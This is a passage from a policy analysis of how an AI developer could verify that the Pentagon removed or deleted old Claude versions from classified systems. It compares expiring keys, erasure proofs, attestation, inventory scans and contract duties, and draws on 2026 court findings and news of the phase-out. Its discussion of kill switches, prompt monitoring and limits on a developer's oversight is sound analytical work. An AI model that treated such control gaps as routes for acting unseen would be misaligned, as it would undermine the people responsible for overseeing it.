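An expiring key would let the developer withdraw a model without receiving any data back from the classified network. A tamper-resistant device on the high side would hold the key to the encrypted weights and release it only while it had a current permit. The developer would send up a small signed permit each month. To withdraw version 5, the developer would stop sending permits, and the device would erase the key after the last one expired. The developer would still have to trust the device, its clock and the assurance that nobody had saved the decrypted weights.

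Permits can get lost on the way. If 5% of the monthly permits never arrive, there is a 46% chance that at least one goes missing in a year. A system that stopped after one missing permit would be unacceptable in a military headquarters. If it stopped only after three in a row, the chance of an accidental stop would fall to about 0.1% a year, but the developer would have to wait three months for a withdrawal to take effect.

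The larger objection is that an expiring key is a kill switch, which would let the developer stop the model against the customer's wishes. The Pentagon feared Anthropic had this power. The government could keep control by issuing the keys itself, but then the developer would again have to take the government's word that the old model was removed.

A proof of secure erasure shows that a device has overwritten its contents. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the method in 2010 for small embedded devices. The checker fills the device's entire memory with random data and then asks for a short code computed from all of that data. If the device has no other storage, it can return the right code only by keeping the random data, which leaves no room for the old contents.

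For a 4 TB drive, the checker would have to send 4 TB of random data, which takes almost nine hours at 1 gigabit a second. Only the short code, perhaps 32 bytes, would have to come back. A checker on the high side could supply the random data so that it wouldn't have to cross the diode.

The proof depends on knowing exactly how much storage the device has. Solid-state drives contain spare memory beyond their stated capacity to replace worn-out sections. On a 4 TB drive with 7% extra, this hidden memory could hold 280 GB, nearly half of the example model. The device must also be disconnected from other computers during the test, because another computer could store the model or the random data for it. The method might suit a portable appliance that is leaving service, but it would be very disruptive in a shared cloud region, where every drive would have to be emptied.

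| Evidence | What it supports best | What must leave the high side | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer statement | Out of service | A reviewed sentence or two | The official doesn't know about a copy, or uses "removed" loosely |
| Inventory scan | Deleted, on the disks scanned | One line | Misses disguised, encrypted and offline copies |
| Cleared staff on site | Out of service, and partly deleted | A fact the employee may repeat | Sees only some systems, on some days |
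| Deletion receipt | Deleted, for registered copies | About 200 characters | The program reports only the copies it knows about |
| Remote attestation | Out of service, on the machines that report | A signed report, or a yes or no | Says nothing about stored files or unregistered machines |
| Destroyed key | Unrecoverable, for encrypted copies | A short confirmation | Someone kept the key or decrypted weights |
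| Expiring key | Unrecoverable, for encrypted copies | Nothing | Same as for a destroyed key; the customer may refuse it |
| Proof of secure erasure | Deleted and unrecoverable, on one device | A short code | Hidden storage or outside help |

A developer would benefit from combining several of these methods that fail for different reasons. For example, attestation covers running servers, and a scan covers disks.

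### Why no message can prove that every copy is gone

A developer cannot tell from a site's messages whether the site kept a copy of an old model. If two sites delete version 5 from every machine, but one had already copied it to a portable drive and locked the drive in a cupboard, that site can still send any message the other can. It can sign the same receipt, pass the same scan, destroy the same keys and let the same inspector look at its servers.

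A faster or wider return path wouldn't let the developer confirm that every copy of the old model was gone. Even with a live connection to every server and a camera in every room, the developer could miss a drive stored in another building. The same is true when an ordinary company on the open internet has downloaded a model under licence.

Proving that a site has a copy of a model is much easier than proving that it doesn't. The developer can send a random number and ask for a hash of that number followed by the whole model, which the site can compute only if it has the model or can reach someone who does. No similar test can prove that a site lacks the model, because a site that has it can always answer as if it didn't. Erasure proofs get around this by limiting the storage in advance, which nobody can do for a whole government.

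The argument depends on ordinary data being copyable. Quantum states can't be copied perfectly, and in 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed how someone holding a message encrypted in quantum states could prove they had destroyed it. Their method doesn't help with weights that a server has to read as ordinary numbers.

Confirmation that a model was removed can be useful evidence without being proof, depending on how likely the developer would be to receive the same confirmation if a copy had survived. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a copy survives somewhere by accident. If officials would sign the same statement whether or not they had missed a copy, their signing it leaves the chance at 30%. If a scan finds four out of five surviving copies and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%.

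### What Anthropic could see in Pentagon systems

A developer may know little about what happens to its model after delivery, as the court record on Claude shows. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed, in the August 2026 order, that Anthropic's role in deploying models on the department's systems was limited to providing the model to the department or a main contractor. Once a model was deployed, the company couldn't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts.

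Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitoring couldn't block anything. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, and the company couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

Most of these findings rest on a sworn declaration by Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the government also relied on the declaration's account of the testing. According to Lin's order, Ramasamy explained that Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one after the department has tested and approved it.

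"Replaces" is as ambiguous as "removed". It implies that the old model stops answering users. Since the department approves the new model and Anthropic has no access, the customer or its contractor must make the switch. Lin doesn't say in her summary who deletes the old files, how soon, or whether anyone tells Anthropic. She didn't need to, because the case was about whether Anthropic could interfere with a model in use.

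Anthropic can't reach a model once it is deployed on a classified network. This helped Anthropic in court, because it meant the company couldn't sabotage the model in the middle of an operation. It also means the company can't check whether an old model has been removed.

Lin noted that the department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects. Its cleared employees could presumably have watched a removal if the department had agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the department's systems, but it isn't publicly known whether the department accepted or whether the help would have included checking for leftover files.

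### The government's fear of future versions

The government first said it was worried about the model already in use. In a declaration of 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By summary judgment, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

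They now feared that Anthropic could secretly change a future version before delivering it, whatever the contract said. Michael also mentioned an audit of the existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions". Lin pointed out that the government didn't claim to have found any wrongdoing. She added that the department decides when to install a new version, so a concern about future models did not justify denying Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

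By this reasoning, the old version should have worried the department least, because the department had tested it and Anthropic couldn't change it. The department could have addressed the stated threat by refusing new versions. It had other reasons to replace Claude altogether, including the contract dispute and the disadvantages of relying on an ageing model, which the appeals court took seriously.

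The audit might have helped with the removal, because auditors looking for intrusions need to know where the software is. But an audit for malicious code isn't an inventory of every copy, and Lin's account gives no method or list of systems.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Some civilian agencies acted within hours. Lin's order quotes or describes their messages, in which officials used words such as "remove" and "terminate" loosely. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to take Claude off its website and make sure nobody could see or use it. The Department of Homeland Security wanted firewall blocks. These steps make sense for a service that runs on someone else's computers, but on a classified network with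 its own copy of the weights, a firewall block would leave the files in place.

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks", and extended the ban to contractors. According to Lin, the memo doesn't define removal or require anyone to tell Anthropic when it is finished.

The department had few ready alternatives. Anthropic's March complaint described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products the military was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Marine Corps had already decided not to use Claude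 in Maven, as one of its colonels said on 20 March (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

The courts didn't stop the department from switching suppliers. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, but expressly left the department free to switch by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation under the other law. According to Axios, this left Anthropic shut out of new Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies. Lin's final ruling on 27 August again let the department end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and noted that it could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove the company's products, with the company's willing participation.

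The Russian broadcaster Business FM reported on 26 August, in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026), that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and that the rest were due to go by the end of September. On 3 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was standing by its ban, although the administration was not entirely united on it.

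On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned". Vincent reported that Michael also said all the work on Maven and Palantir's systems had moved months earlier and the rest would be finished by the end of the month. The 90% figure was the same as two weeks before, so progress may have stalled, or officials may have been repeating a round number.

It is also unclear what the 90% measures. If Claude was built into 50 systems, moving 45 of them would be 90%, even if the other five had most of the users. "Transitioned" suggests that a system now sends its requests to another company's model. That would mean Claude was out of service there, but not necessarily that anyone had deleted the model files.

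The appeals court upheld the ban on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Ten days later, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had had to move Maven's intelligence analysis to other models. A Korean account of the same story, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), attributes a delay of about two months to Claude's presence in several systems. However, the BBC's report came 34 days after the 180-day deadline and 220 days after the president's order.

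"Stopped using" again describes whether the models were in service, not whether they were deleted. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, may also be an exception. It began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports cited by Lin. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the October reports covered the agency, whether it had received an exemption or whether it had stopped using Mythos by then.

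### Who checked, and whether anyone told Anthropic

No public account names a person or office that verified the removal. Michael gave reporters a percentage and a target date, but Vincent's article mentions no scan, audit or certificate to support them. Earlier in the year, the department declined to discuss details of the transition with Scientific American.

Someone in the department presumably kept a list, since the 90% figure would be hard to calculate without one. The list may have been very good, but outsiders can't tell whether it covered test systems, backups, tuned versions and copies held by contractors, or only the programs that depended on Claude.

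There is also no public sign that the department formally notified Anthropic. The company could follow the news reports, and it may have learned more from Palantir or a cloud provider, which would know when it stopped paying for Claude or offering the model to military users. The end of payments is reasonable evidence that a model is out of service, but a customer could still keep a copy on a backup disk without paying.

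If the department ever wanted Claude back, a leftover copy would let it skip a new transfer, but it would also let the department avoid asking for a current version. Anyone worried about the theft of Claude's weights would want to know whether such copies exist, and neither court's ruling requires the department to say.

### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement with the department the same weekend as the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said in its published description that the models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safety software, and that cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers would be involved.

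This could give OpenAI a much better view than Anthropic had, because cleared engineers who help run a model would normally know which version is answering users. They could also ask about backups, and a cloud-only arrangement should leave fewer places to search than one that lets the military put copies on vehicles or portable machines. If OpenAI updates its safety software on the classified network, its staff there will need to know which model the software is working with.

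OpenAI presented these terms mainly as a way to keep its models within agreed uses. In describing them, it didn't promise that its staff would witness deletions or be allowed to tell uncleared colleagues about them. The cloud provider or the department could still have copies that OpenAI's staff never see. Staff whose access depends on the customer's goodwill may also lose that access in a dispute, when the developer would most want to check.

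In an internal memo that The Information published and Lin's order quotes, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was talking about misuse rather than deletion, and as the head of a rival company that had just lost its Pentagon business, he was hardly a neutral judge. Still, the value of cleared staff depends on what the contract lets them see and do.

### Whether the return path is the main obstacle

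The lack of a return path makes it harder for a developer to confirm a removal, but it probably isn't the main obstacle, since a reviewed letter or a short receipt can leave the network by another route. Michael told reporters at a conference how much of the classified work had moved and when the rest would follow, so a two-line notice to the developer should usually be possible too.

If the Pentagon had only installed an automatic return path in early 2026, Anthropic would still have received no notice, because nobody appears to have had a duty to send one. The contract could have required a named official to report the date each version went out of service, the date staff deleted the working copies, and the systems they had searched. Anthropic could then have had that report within a few weeks through an ordinary human review, even without an automatic return path.

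The lack of a duty to report therefore seems to be the biggest obstacle to confirming that a model is out of service or that staff have deleted the known copies. It is also the cheapest obstacle to remove, since doing so takes a contract clause instead of new equipment. The customer might still resist, because a department that is angry with its supplier has little reason to accept new obligations towards it. The parties would need to agree on the clause before a dispute arose.

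A developer who wants to know that nobody could ever restore the model faces a harder limit, because deleting the known copies does not prove that no others exist. Better contracts, cleared staff and hardware can make a surviving copy less likely, but they cannot rule out one on a forgotten drive.

The return path matters most when the use of the model is itself secret, because the agency can't announce that it has deleted a model it can't admit to having, even if the contract requires it to.
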